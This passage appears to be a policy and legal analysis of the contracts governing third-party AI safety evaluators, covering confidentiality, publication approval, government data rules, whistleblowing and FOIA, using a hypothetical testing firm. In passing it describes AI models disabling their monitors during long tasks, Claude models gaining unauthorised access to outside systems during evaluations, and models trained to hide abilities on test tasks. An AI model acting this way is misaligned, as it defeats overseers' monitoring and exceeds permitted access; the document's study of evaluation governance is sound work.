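Feedback clauses tend to favour the developer. Under OpenAI's 2025 services agreement, the company may use a customer's feedback "without restriction or compensation", and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* likewise let the company use feedback without any obligation to the customer. These clauses matter more to a testing firm than to most customers because feedback is the product it sells. If the invented firm reports a failure and explains how its alert module would catch it, the developer could claim a free licence to the method. The contract should limit feedback to comments on the developer's model and exclude the tool, the tasks and the scoring rules.

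Developers also suggest changes to the firm's tool. For example, a developer's engineer may suggest that an alert check the backup log too. If the firm adds the check, the developer might later claim a share in the module. A short licence covering such suggestions would prevent this.

A time limit is probably the easiest of these clauses to obtain, because the developer gives up less. But test tasks go out of date quickly, and after two years the second developer may no longer want them. The firm could propose that restrictions on a task end when the developer fixes the failure or after 12 months, whichever comes first, with a longer period for failures that would help someone build a weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack.

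### Public terms on competition, outputs and benchmarking

When the invented firm tests a released model through an ordinary account, the developer's public terms apply unless another agreement overrides them. Those terms are much looser on outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic give the customer any rights they have in the model's answers, and Google does not claim ownership of what its Gemini service generates. The public terms are stricter about competition.

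OpenAI's agreement bars customers from using outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products and services. Customers may build models that classify or organise data, but only if they do not distribute or sell them. The ban does not apply to a monitoring firm's alert module if the module is ordinary code rather than an AI model. If the firm trains a small model on OpenAI's outputs to recognise suspicious behaviour, it can safely use that model in-house. Selling the model is riskier, because OpenAI offers its own moderation tools and could argue that the firm's model competes with them.

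The agreement dates from May 2025. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, OpenAI now has a version dated 1 January 2026 that still gives customers ownership of outputs. A firm should check the competition clause in the version it accepts.

Anthropic's ban is wider. The US government version of its commercial terms bars customers from using the service to build a competing "product or service", so the alert module could fall under the ban even if it contains no AI model. Customers also may not support anyone else's attempt to do so. If the invented firm sold test tasks written with Claude to a second developer, which then trained its own model on them, Anthropic could argue that the firm had helped to train a competitor. The standard commercial terms date from June 2025, and ConductAtlas found them still in place in October 2026. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12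 Terms of Service*, written for schools, contain the same ban, which suggests that it was not drafted with safety testing in mind.

Google's Gemini terms forbid customers from developing models that compete with services such as the Gemini API. Like OpenAI's, this restriction is aimed at models and seems to allow an ordinary monitoring program.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
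| What may a customer not build? | Competing AI models, using outputs | Any competing product or service | Competing models |
| Who owns outputs? | Customer | Customer | Google does not claim them |
| Is benchmarking restricted? | No ban in the May 2025 agreement | The use restrictions do not mention it | Google Cloud has set conditions on publishing results |

A benchmark is a standard set of tests used to compare products. Google Cloud's terms have for some years let customers publish benchmark results only if they include enough detail for others to repeat the tests and allow Google to benchmark their products in return. These conditions are reasonable for measuring the speed of a database, but the first could require the invented firm to publish its 500 private tasks along with its results. The firm should check whether the current Google Cloud terms apply to its account.

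Some companies that host other developers' models ban benchmarking. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, ran the same 128 tasks on one model through several hosting companies and got very different scores. They withheld the name of one host because its terms prohibit benchmarking, and they acknowledge that outsiders cannot reproduce that result.

A contract that doesn't ban benchmarking can still prohibit some tests. OpenAI's business agreement forbids customers from bypassing safety measures, so a jailbreak test needs separate permission. Its consumer terms also forbid extracting outputs automatically, so an engineer who runs the 500 tasks by script on a personal account would breach them even if every task were harmless.

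### Developer data that comes through the government

A firm that receives a developer's data from a government agency can owe duties to the developer even if the two have never signed anything.

In defence contracts, these duties come mainly from DFARS clause 252.227-7025. It applies to technical data and software that the government passes to a contractor with a restrictive legend, a notice stating who owns the material and what others may do with it. If the legend gives the government limited or restricted rights, the contractor may use the material only to perform that contract, and needs the owner's written permission to show it to anyone the clause does not authorise. Under a government purpose rights legend, the contractor still needs the owner's permission to use the material commercially.

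The clause also lets the owner sue the contractor directly for unauthorised release or disclosure, which a developer usually cannot do when its only contract is with the institute. The contractor must bind its employees to the same limits before they see the material, and must indemnify the government.

Some contractors advise the government on a programme instead of supplying it. The clause lets the data's owner require these support contractors to sign an NDA, but the NDA may not add further restrictions unless both sides agree. If the invented firm qualifies, it can refuse a developer's standard supplier agreement and offer an NDA that only carries out the clause. Running tests may or may not count as this kind of advice, so the firm should ask the contracting officer.

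The clause gives much less protection to what the firm discovers itself. A manual describing the model can carry a legend, but the transcript of a failure that the firm's engineer provokes will not carry one unless someone adds it. The government also did not furnish that failure in any ordinary sense. A developer that wants to restrict the 200 new tasks therefore cannot rely on 252.227-7025 alone. It needs a clause about test results, either in a direct contract or as a flow-down from the institute.

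Civilian contracts have rules with similar effects. Under the general data clause, a contractor must follow the restrictive markings on data it receives for the work. Under a long-standing FAR rule, 9.505-4, a contractor that sees other companies' proprietary information while providing advisory and assistance services to the government must also agree with those companies to protect the information for as long as it remains proprietary and to use it only for the purpose they supplied it for. The government is rewriting the FAR, so the rule may appear under another number.

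That rule would create two problems for a firm with a contract like OpenAI's. First, a two-year limit on secrecy would be little help if the government requires protection for as long as the information is proprietary. Second, the contracting officer must obtain a copy of the agreement, but OpenAI's supplier terms make the agreement itself confidential, so the firm needs an exception for the contracting officer before it signs.

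The FAR's conflict-of-interest rules aim to stop a contractor from gaining an unfair advantage through information it gets on a government job, and from taking on work that could bias its judgement. The invented firm could have both problems. It would learn how one developer's model fails while preparing to sell a product to another, and it might be lenient with a developer that could become a customer. If NIST later asked it to compare monitoring tools, it would have to evaluate its own product.

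These conflicts do not automatically disqualify the firm. Contracting officers can accept a plan to reduce them, with measures such as separate teams, disclosure of every developer the firm works for, and a promise not to evaluate its own product. The firm should offer the plan with its bid, because an officer who learns of the planned sale halfway through the contract has fewer options and less reason to trust the firm.

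### Whether narrower terms would protect developers

Developers have real reasons for secrecy. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators with deep access could learn how to bypass a model's safeguards, and that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. Even limited access to a model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to each word, can reveal details of its size and design. An evaluator that works for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how between them.

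Developers worry about protecting their methods even from their own staff. SiliconANGLE (July 2025) reported that OpenAI had restricted the sharing of code, data and conversations between teams on some projects, including its o1 model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outsiders may be unable to exactly repeat some tests because the techniques depend on sensitive company property.

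A ban on disclosure already protects against leaks as far as a contract can. A ban on use adds little, since a firm can run its alert module privately for a customer without leaking anything. Limiting what the firm holds protects against theft by hackers better than contract terms do. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of what evaluators opened, and access limited to what each person needs. They conclude that such measures can probably manage the risks, but their paper argues for wider access, and a developer might weigh the evidence differently.

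The fear of helping rivals is harder to answer, because the reuse itself causes the harm. The second developer could learn from the 200 tasks which weaknesses the first developer's model had, and perhaps something about how it was trained. It seems fair to restrict those tasks until the weaknesses are fixed, and to keep engineers who saw the model's internals off a rival's project for a few months.

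The same argument is much weaker for the alert module. If the module contains no prompts, outputs or details from the first developer's model, the second developer gets a better monitor and learns almost nothing about its competitor. Banning the sale would leave the second developer's model less well monitored, which seems contrary to the purpose of a safety contract. The first developer also has a weaker claim to control work the government paid for than work it paid for itself.

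A developer's best argument for a blanket ban on reuse is that it is easy to enforce. The developer cannot see the firm's code, and a few lines in the module could encode a secret about its model. Under narrower terms, the developer would have to trust the firm to leave such secrets out. One solution is to let the developer, or an outside engineer whom both sides trust, inspect the module before the first sale. The reviewer would have perhaps 15 working days to object, and could object only to specific confidential information. The firm would remove anything the reviewer properly identified and sell the rest. Using an outside engineer would cost more, but the firm would not have to show its source code to a company that might build a competing monitor.

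## Publishing findings and sharing them with others

The invented firm can own its report on the unreleased model and still need the developer's permission to publish it. Contracts give developers roughly four levels of control. Under a right of approval, the developer can block publication. Under a right of removal, it can delete agreed kinds of secrets but must let the firm publish the rest. With notice alone, it sees the draft before publication and can comment on it. At the lowest level, it has no say. Real agreements often combine these levels, and some also let the developer withdraw from the whole exercise.

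### Approval of the text

OpenAI's supplier terms, which require written approval before publication, are the clearest public example of the highest level. OpenAI says its review is meant to protect confidentiality and check facts. The contract excerpt does not limit approval to those grounds or set a deadline for a reply, so a developer with this clause could block the invented firm's report by never answering. OpenAI has approved reports by METR and Irregular on GPT-5 and by Apollo Research on its o1 model. It has not published a list of refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how common they are.

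METR said in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that it had worked under an NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. It added that no other report on its website had needed such approval. Because communications staff normally look after a company's image, the review may have covered more than accuracy and confidentiality.

METR had even less freedom in its first tests, of GPT-4 and Claude. It later said the work "was all under NDA" and that it had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. This was one reason it asked people not to call the tests audits. In its own account of GPT-4, OpenAI did disclose some limits of the test, such as the testers' lack of access to the final version.

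Approval rights were still in use in 2026. Anthropic could veto or redact Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes' *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which they wrote for METR and published in October. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments, without altering their conclusions. Although the full text was published, readers could not check all of the reasoning, because the reviewers had also read Anthropic's internal risk report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future, because they began the review before Anthropic announced a new approach to independent evaluators.

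### Removal of defined secrets

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete contract of this kind from outside frontier AI. The paper studied about 4 million job applications scored by the hiring software of one company, pymetrics, and its appendix reproduces the researchers' data agreement with that company.

Under the agreement, the company sees a draft at least 30 days before publication and may require the researchers to delete its confidential information, but it cannot demand other changes. If the draft contains something patentable that relates directly to the company's data, the company can ask for up to 30 more days to allow time for a patent filing. It must also let the researchers disclose enough about the data to publish their results completely and accurately, which limits how much it can delete.

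If the findings are negative, a separate clause in the agreement allows the company to start fixing the problem before the researchers submit their paper, and to have the paper describe what it did. The researchers found that about 11% of the positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants under the US standard for employment discrimination. They published that result with the company's name, so the terms worked in a case where the company had a reason to object.

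The agreement still left the company some power, because either side could end it on 30 days' notice and the researchers would then have had to stop using the data. Their right to publish would have survived termination, but it would have been of little use if they had not finished the analysis.

The most important part of the agreement is its definition of confidential information, which covers only what a party provides in writing and clearly marks as confidential, so it excludes any pattern the researchers discovered themselves. Under the much wider definition in OpenAI's supplier excerpts, the same deletion right would let a developer remove nearly all of the invented firm's results.

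Anthropic had the broader kind of deletion right in a later METR project. It could redact any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The review was part of a larger study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's acknowledgement that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration.

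METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers at least know that material is missing. Without that right, they would have seen a thinly supported conclusion and might have blamed METR's reasoning.

An evaluator can make such a statement only if it has seen what the developer removed. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. In May, METR (2026) updated a review of an earlier Anthropic report. As another precaution, it published the original and the update together, with an appendix on how they differed.

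### Notice only

The nearest example of the third level is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report covering all four.

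The companies had no right to approve that public report. They received a draft a week before the planned publication date, explicitly as notice. METR made small corrections and added some information in response to the companies' comments.

The companies could redact or anonymise their own non-public information, so the arrangement gave them more than notice. METR disclosed these changes publicly only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it called subjective. It also let any company withdraw without public mention before approving information for the report. Readers would not have known if a fifth company had joined, received an unflattering private report and left. Each company therefore had something close to a veto over its own part of the report, but not over what METR wrote about the others.

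### The on-site assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the known terms of two evaluations that took place inside developers' offices in 2026.

In March, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of its system for monitoring AI agents. METR included findings from this work in the Frontier Risk Report. METR's public account does not describe a formal process for escalating problems that Anthropic refused to fix. Anthropic fixed one gap in less than a day.

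METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI in July and August, after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. That exception is useful because readers could learn what the investigators had been allowed to examine, even if OpenAI removed much of what they found. OpenAI's right to redact was otherwise far broader than the one in the hiring study. The published report discusses the significance of the redactions.

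Both companies' chief executives have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed letting developers redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. A testing firm should ask for a definition of "commercially sensitive", since a developer could lose sales if it became known that its model disables its monitor.

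### Publishing without the developer's consent

The fourth level is mostly available for models that are already public. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, tested whether Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok would help plan attacks. The developers did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

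The developers could still comment on the report before it was published. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* describes their written responses. GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between platforms. GAO also chose to withhold its prompts and methods, and did not say which platform produced each detailed finding.

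A private firm that tests a public model through an ordinary account has no NDA restricting its report, but it must follow the terms of service. For an unreleased model, the developer controls access and almost always asks for something in return.

### When the invented firm could publish

Suppose the firm finishes its report on 1 March 2027 and sends it to the developer the same day. The table shows the earliest date the firm could publish under each set of terms, leaving aside any government limits.

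| Terms | Earliest publication | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's supplier excerpts | When the developer approves | Any objection, or no reply |
| Hiring-study agreement | 31 March | A patent request, until 30 April at the latest |
| NIST's 2023 consortium template | 31 March | A dispute over proprietary information |
| One week's notice, as in METR's pilot | 8 March | Earlier clearance of non-public information |
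| No developer control | 1 March | The firm's own caution |

The hiring-study agreement and the NIST template both allow 30 days for review. The template also bars disclosure before the review period ends, so the firm could not describe its results in a conference talk on 20 March. The hiring-study agreement is more generous to researchers submitting a short abstract. If the abstract contains negative findings, the company gets only five days to start remedial work before the researchers submit it, compared with 30 days for a paper.

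METR's one-week figure is a little misleading because the companies had already cleared their non-public information. METR's assessment period ended on 16 March 2026, and its report appeared in May. The hypothetical firm should expect a similar wait if its report depends on what it saw inside the developer's systems.

If the institute and the developer each have 30 days to review the draft, the firm should send it to both on the same day, because consecutive reviews would take until 30 April. If the report explains how the alert module works, the firm also needs to file any patent application before publication to protect its rights in Europe.

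### What review adds, and what it costs

Outside evaluators can misunderstand systems they have only seen for a few days, and developers can correct them. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six because OpenAI agreed to extra visits. Those visits let them clarify questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report, and review probably improved it.

Security is another good reason for developers to read a draft. The invented firm might not realise that a harmless-looking log reveals how the developer's safeguards work. That risk justifies removing the log from the report, but it doesn't justify blocking publication. GAO's report also suggests that evaluators can withhold dangerous details without a developer forcing them to.

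A right to approve publication gives the developer much more control than it needs to check accuracy or protect security. The developer can delay a report until after a product launch, or refuse consent until the summary is softened. This may happen rarely, but readers cannot tell when it has, so they have reason to discount even a favourable report that no one has altered.

METR has been unusually open about the subtler effects. In its account of the Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledges that it offered the silent exit and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because it needed good relationships with companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite prominent comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. It made these concessions even though the companies had no veto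 over the report, so removing the right of approval does not make an evaluator independent.

The invented firm would be under more pressure than METR, because it hopes to sell its program to developers. The same problem has come up with embedded evaluators. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The work is led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty, whose contracts with the UK institute also cover AI safety. Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

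Four of the largest developers gave METR extensive access in 2026 without getting a right to approve its public report, though some others might give outsiders less access without that right. A small firm has less bargaining power than METR and may not get the same terms. It should still start by offering the developer time to correct errors and a right to delete specific secrets, since these address the developer's best reasons for wanting review.

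### Limits that come from the government

The government may stop the firm from publishing even if the developer consents. CAISI's own public reporting has stopped. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented Executive Order 14409 (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Three weeks later Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, sent the White House a letter asking it to let CAISI publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

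The letter refers only to "reports" of the halt, so it does not independently confirm them. The Associated Press (AP) provided better confirmation in November and reported that Congress had been asking about the halt since August. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions. No written order appears to be public, so the scope of the halt is unclear.

The halt does not seem to cover everything that CAISI's partners publish. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes Scale AI's October 2026 release of DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale developed with CAISI under a CRADA. Scale reported how about 30 frontier models had performed but kept the test data private. This is only somewhat encouraging for the invented firm, because a chemistry benchmark is much less sensitive than a report on how one developer's unreleased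 model fails.

The firm's own contract limits what it can publish. The general civilian data clause normally lets the firm publish new material, but the special works clause does not. Defence contracts have traditionally included another clause, DFARS 252.204-7000, which requires contractors to get approval before releasing even unclassified information about the contract. They must request approval at least 10 business days before release. The clause exempts information that is already public and some fundamental research.

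Classification is stricter because neither the firm nor the developer can waive it. Under long-standing rules, the US government can classify information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, if disclosure could damage national security. The invented firm's findings could qualify because the government is paying for them. Results from tests that the firm ran on a public model with its own money normally would not. Officials may not classify information just to avoid embarrassment, but a firm that suspects this still has to challenge the decision through official channels and keep the information secret in the meantime.

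Classification can even keep a result from the developer. Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when developers and researchers may see assessments from the government's classified cyber tests, according to the office of Senator Ted Budd. If the invented firm's work became part of those tests, its engineers might not be able to tell the developer's uncleared staff what to fix. Before work begins, the firm should ask which results the agency expects to classify and who may see them.

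Export controls can apply to unclassified information too. Under US rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as an export, even inside the United States. A general account of a model's failure probably would not need a licence, but software for breaking into computers or detailed weapons information in a transcript might. The main commercial export rules generally do not apply to information that is already published. They also exempt some technical exchanges about software vulnerabilities with the people responsible for fixing them. It is less certain how far that exemption covers flaws in AI models, so a firm should get advice before it sends a transcript abroad.

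### Warning a second developer

Suppose the firm discovers that the first developer's model often disables its monitor during long tasks, and suspects that the second developer's model does the same. Terms like those in OpenAI's supplier excerpts would bar the firm from telling the second developer, and from using what it learned to quietly check the second developer's model.

The first developer has some reason to object to a warning to its rival, especially if it has not fixed the flaw. Leaving out the developer's name helps only a little when there are so few frontier developers that the rival can guess it. But if both models have the flaw, withholding the warning leaves the rival's customers exposed to a known danger.

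The firm could ask the first developer to pass on the warning. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, so a channel between developers exists. But the first developer decides whether to use it.

The firm could instead run its 500 old tasks on the second developer's model, if it has a contract to test that model. A failure would be a new finding about the second model, which the firm could report to the second developer. Staff who have not seen the first model should do this work.

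It would be better to deal with this in the original NDA, which could let the firm describe a flaw to another affected developer once the first developer has fixed it, or after 90 days, a common deadline in software security. The firm would leave out the first developer's name, prompts and transcripts. For a flaw that could help someone cause mass casualties, the NDA could require the firm to warn other affected developers through a government institute and give only the details needed for a fix.

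The firm needs more freedom to discuss faults in its own tool. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. All four happened in evaluations built by the same partner, and a misconfiguration had connected those evaluations to the open internet. A testing firm that discovers such a fault while working for one developer should warn every other customer that uses the same test environment. That warning could breach the firm's NDA if the NDA covers everything it learns during the work.

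### Telling another government or a customer

If a firm working for CAISI thinks Britain's AI Security Institute should know about a serious flaw, it can probably share the finding most easily through CAISI, whose memorandum with the UK institute provides for confidential sharing of results. Sending the report directly could require consent from both NIST and the developer, and possibly an export licence. The UK institute has continued to publish some of its own work, including an incident report, mentioned in Anthropic's assessment, about its testing of Claude Mythos 5.

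*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) on behalf of an international network of government institutes, recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. For example, evaluators could securely send a jailbreak method to the model's developer or to an institute in the network, but give only a general description in a public report. The guidance is sensible, but it does not override an NDA, so the firm's contract has to name the institutes that may receive the fuller version.

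Sharing findings with customers is harder. A hospital might run the first developer's released model with the invented firm's monitor, when the firm knows from its confidential work that the monitor misses a certain kind of failure. The firm cannot explain this without revealing the flaw, but saying that the monitor works well with that model could mislead the hospital. Until it has permission to speak, the firm should make no claims about how well the monitor works with that model, and should consider suspending use of the monitor there.

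People outside the contract may also need to know about a finding, such as a company whose systems a model entered during a test. Anthropic notified the affected parties in all four of its incidents. The invented firm's NDA should let it notify them itself if the developer has not done so within a few days.

### What an NDA cannot prevent

Several laws protect people who report wrongdoing, whatever their NDA says, though each has limits. The most relevant U.S. law for the invented firm is 41 U.S.C. § 4712, which bars federal contractors and subcontractors from punishing employees who report certain problems, including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Employees may report to members of Congress, an inspector general, GAO or the officials who oversee the contract, among others. An employer cannot make them waive this protection.

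The law does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist or a rival developer. It also has an exception for intelligence agencies, which could matter if the contract is with the National Security Agency. It mainly protects employees from their employer, so a developer that sued the engineer for breaking an NDA would not obviously be violating the law, though a court might refuse to enforce the NDA against a legitimate report.

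A separate federal law, section 1833 of title 18, protects individuals from liability under trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court filings made under seal. Employers must mention it in confidentiality agreements with employees and individual contractors. An employer that leaves it out cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from the employee or contractor for misusing a trade secret.

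This immunity may not cover a safety tester who reports only that a model is dangerous, because a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken the law. The tester would have a much better case if the developer had falsely told investors that it had fixed the problem. Securities rules also bar companies from using NDAs to stop people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

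California's 2025 frontier AI law protects developers' own safety staff who report catastrophic risks, but probably not the staff of an outside tester. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects people who work for contractors and suppliers, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. In Britain, a worker's agreement with an employer cannot validly prevent a protected disclosure.

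Because these protections leave gaps, Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessment agreements preserve whistleblowing rights, make exceptions to confidentiality and forbid retaliation by the developer or the evaluator's employer. They also suggest taking serious problems first to a senior safety official at the developer, then to its board and, in exceptional cases, to a government body. For the invented firm, the last step is the most valuable because it would cover a grave danger that involves no breach of law. The agreement should name the government body and let the firm contact it without the developer's consent.

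Courts and agencies can also force the firm to hand over information, and an NDA does not excuse it from obeying a valid subpoena. Most NDAs therefore allow disclosure that the law requires, on conditions. OpenAI's researcher excerpt requires the recipient to make diligent efforts to limit the disclosure and obtain confidential treatment, and to let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The hiring-study agreement requires only reasonable notice. The firm should add "where the law permits" to both clauses, since an investigator can sometimes obtain an order that forbids the firm from telling the developer.

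The exception for required disclosures does not apply when an official merely asks for information. The law does not require a firm to supply its transcripts because a member of Congress writes to ask for them, or because the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating AI developers, makes an informal call. A firm that wants to cooperate can ask for a subpoena, which would bring the disclosure within the exception.

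## Keeping the firm's own tool confidential

The hypothetical firm has secrets too, mainly its 500 test tasks and the detection method in its monitoring program. Copyright does not protect that method. The developer could learn these secrets because it may see everything the firm runs on the developer's systems. The government may have to release what it holds to the public, or may pass it to another contractor.

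A developer can spoil the tasks unintentionally if it logs the prompts containing them and later trains a new model on those logs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test data in the training of about half of the 31 models they examined, and Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that leaks inflate scores more in larger models. A developer could also misuse the tasks on purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a developer could train a model to hide its abilities on particular tasks, or to behave safely only on those tasks.

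### What US law protects

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for federal officials and employees to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes or operations without legal authority. Violators face a fine or up to a year in prison, and must lose their jobs.

The Act has large gaps. It covers federal employees and private-sector staff formally assigned to an agency, but it does not mention ordinary contractors. If NIST gave the firm's program to a support contractor whose engineer leaked it, the Act probably would not apply to the engineer. According to *Protection Of Government Property*, part of an archived Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, the government must also prove that the official knew that policy, regulation or law forbade the disclosure. A written promise of secrecy from NIST would make that easier to prove. The firm cannot sue under the Act,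 but it can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing information that the Act protects.

A competitor is more likely to get the tool through a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request, which anyone can file. FOIA applies to records that an agency holds, so the firm is safest if NIST never has a copy. If NIST has one, the firm has to rely on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from someone outside the federal government.

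Under FOIA, several courts define a trade secret narrowly, as something directly linked to the process of making a product. The program's source code might qualify, but the test tasks fit this definition poorly. The firm would therefore do better to argue that the tasks are confidential commercial information.

The Supreme Court made that argument easier in 2019. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked for data on food-stamp payments to individual shops. Under a 1974 test, the government usually had to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, and the lower courts ordered release because the predicted harm was speculative. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Department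 of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that the Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

The Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide* tells agencies how to apply the ruling. They first ask whether the owner customarily keeps the information private. If so, the information is confidential when the government gave an express or implied assurance of secrecy. Without that assurance, it is still confidential unless the government indicated that it would publish it.

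The firm therefore has to take most of its precautions before it delivers anything. It should bind its staff, freelancers and customers to secrecy, and keep a record of who has seen the tasks. It should get NIST's promise of confidentiality written into the contract, and check the tender documents and NIST's website for notices that submissions may become public.

The 200 new tasks are less protected than the 500 old ones. The general civilian data clause lets the government publish the text of new tasks, so someone requesting them could argue that the firm never had an assurance of secrecy. The Department of Justice's FOIA guide describes an appeals court ruling that documents are no longer trade secrets under Exemption 4 once their owner lets the government lend or release them. A separate promise to keep the 200 tasks secret would help answer that argument. If CAISI's staff rewrite some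 of the firm's tasks, the rewritten parts may not count as information obtained from the firm, so the firm should ask CAISI to keep the originals in a separate file.

A nonprofit can also use Exemption 4, but only if it has a commercial interest in the information. Courts have refused to treat a noncommercial scientist's research design as commercial, but a professor who had filed patent applications and formed a company qualified. A nonprofit tester that charges for its work should keep evidence of those charges.

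Even when information is confidential, agencies must show that releasing it would cause foreseeable harm before they can withhold it. Some courts require an explanation of how release would damage the owner's business, while a federal court in California has held that the loss of privacy is enough. The firm should have a short statement ready that explains how tasks lose their value once published. Agencies normally notify a company before releasing its information, and the deadline to respond may be short, so the firm should name someone to answer the notice.

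The $2 million price will probably become public, because government payments reflect the government's own actions and the firm has little claim to keep them secret. The firm's name may become public too. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Justice Department had not explained in enough detail why certain contractors' names were commercial information.

It is also unclear whether NIST could choose to release the firm's confidential information. Before 2019 the same court had held that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least everything in Exemption 4, so an agency that was allowed to withhold such information normally had to do so. The *Argus Leader* decision broadened the exemption but may not have broadened the Act. The exemption applies only to public release. Whether NIST may share the tool with another contractor depends on the contract's data clauses and the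 firm's markings.

### The argument for privacy on both sides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that most proposals for outside testing protect the developer's secrets and neglect the evaluator's. They define a mutual privacy problem as one where the model's owner and the evaluator each need something from the other that the other wants to keep private.

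The invented example has both overlaps. The firm may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer has good reason to restrict. The developer also needs to know that the firm is staying within agreed limits. It doesn't need to read the firm's tasks for that, but the easiest way to check is to watch what the firm does, which reveals the tasks.

Evaluators usually reach a model through an API, a connection that the developer operates, so the developer could read every prompt. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. Some test makers therefore withhold their best questions. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set instead of their fully private one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) also gives an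 ARC-AGI-2 score from a semi-private set. While testing is voluntary, evaluators have little power to demand better terms because a developer can refuse to be tested.

One objection is that secret tests are hard to scrutinise. If the firm reports that a model failed 12 of 200 tasks and nobody else can see the tasks, neither the developer nor the public can tell whether they were fair. The international guidance that ISED published recommends that evaluators explain why they built a test and which risks it covers, so that readers can judge whether its design suits its purpose. Bucknall and colleagues find this objection compelling and suggest accrediting evaluators and allowing more secrecy for tests that involve national security than for others. The firm could also explain its method publicly, release a few sample tasks and let an independent reviewer see the rest.

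The other objection is that developers can help evaluators who share their methods. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give evaluators more access and information instead. Evaluators might then waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they would stay more independent.

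That reply works for testing, but a developer can't fix a failure it knows only as a score. The firm could keep its tasks secret until the test is over, then show the developer the ones the model failed and stop using them to test that developer's models. This would use up some of the 500 tasks each time, so the firm should include the cost of replacing them in its price.

### The OpenMined trial with Anthropic and the UK institute

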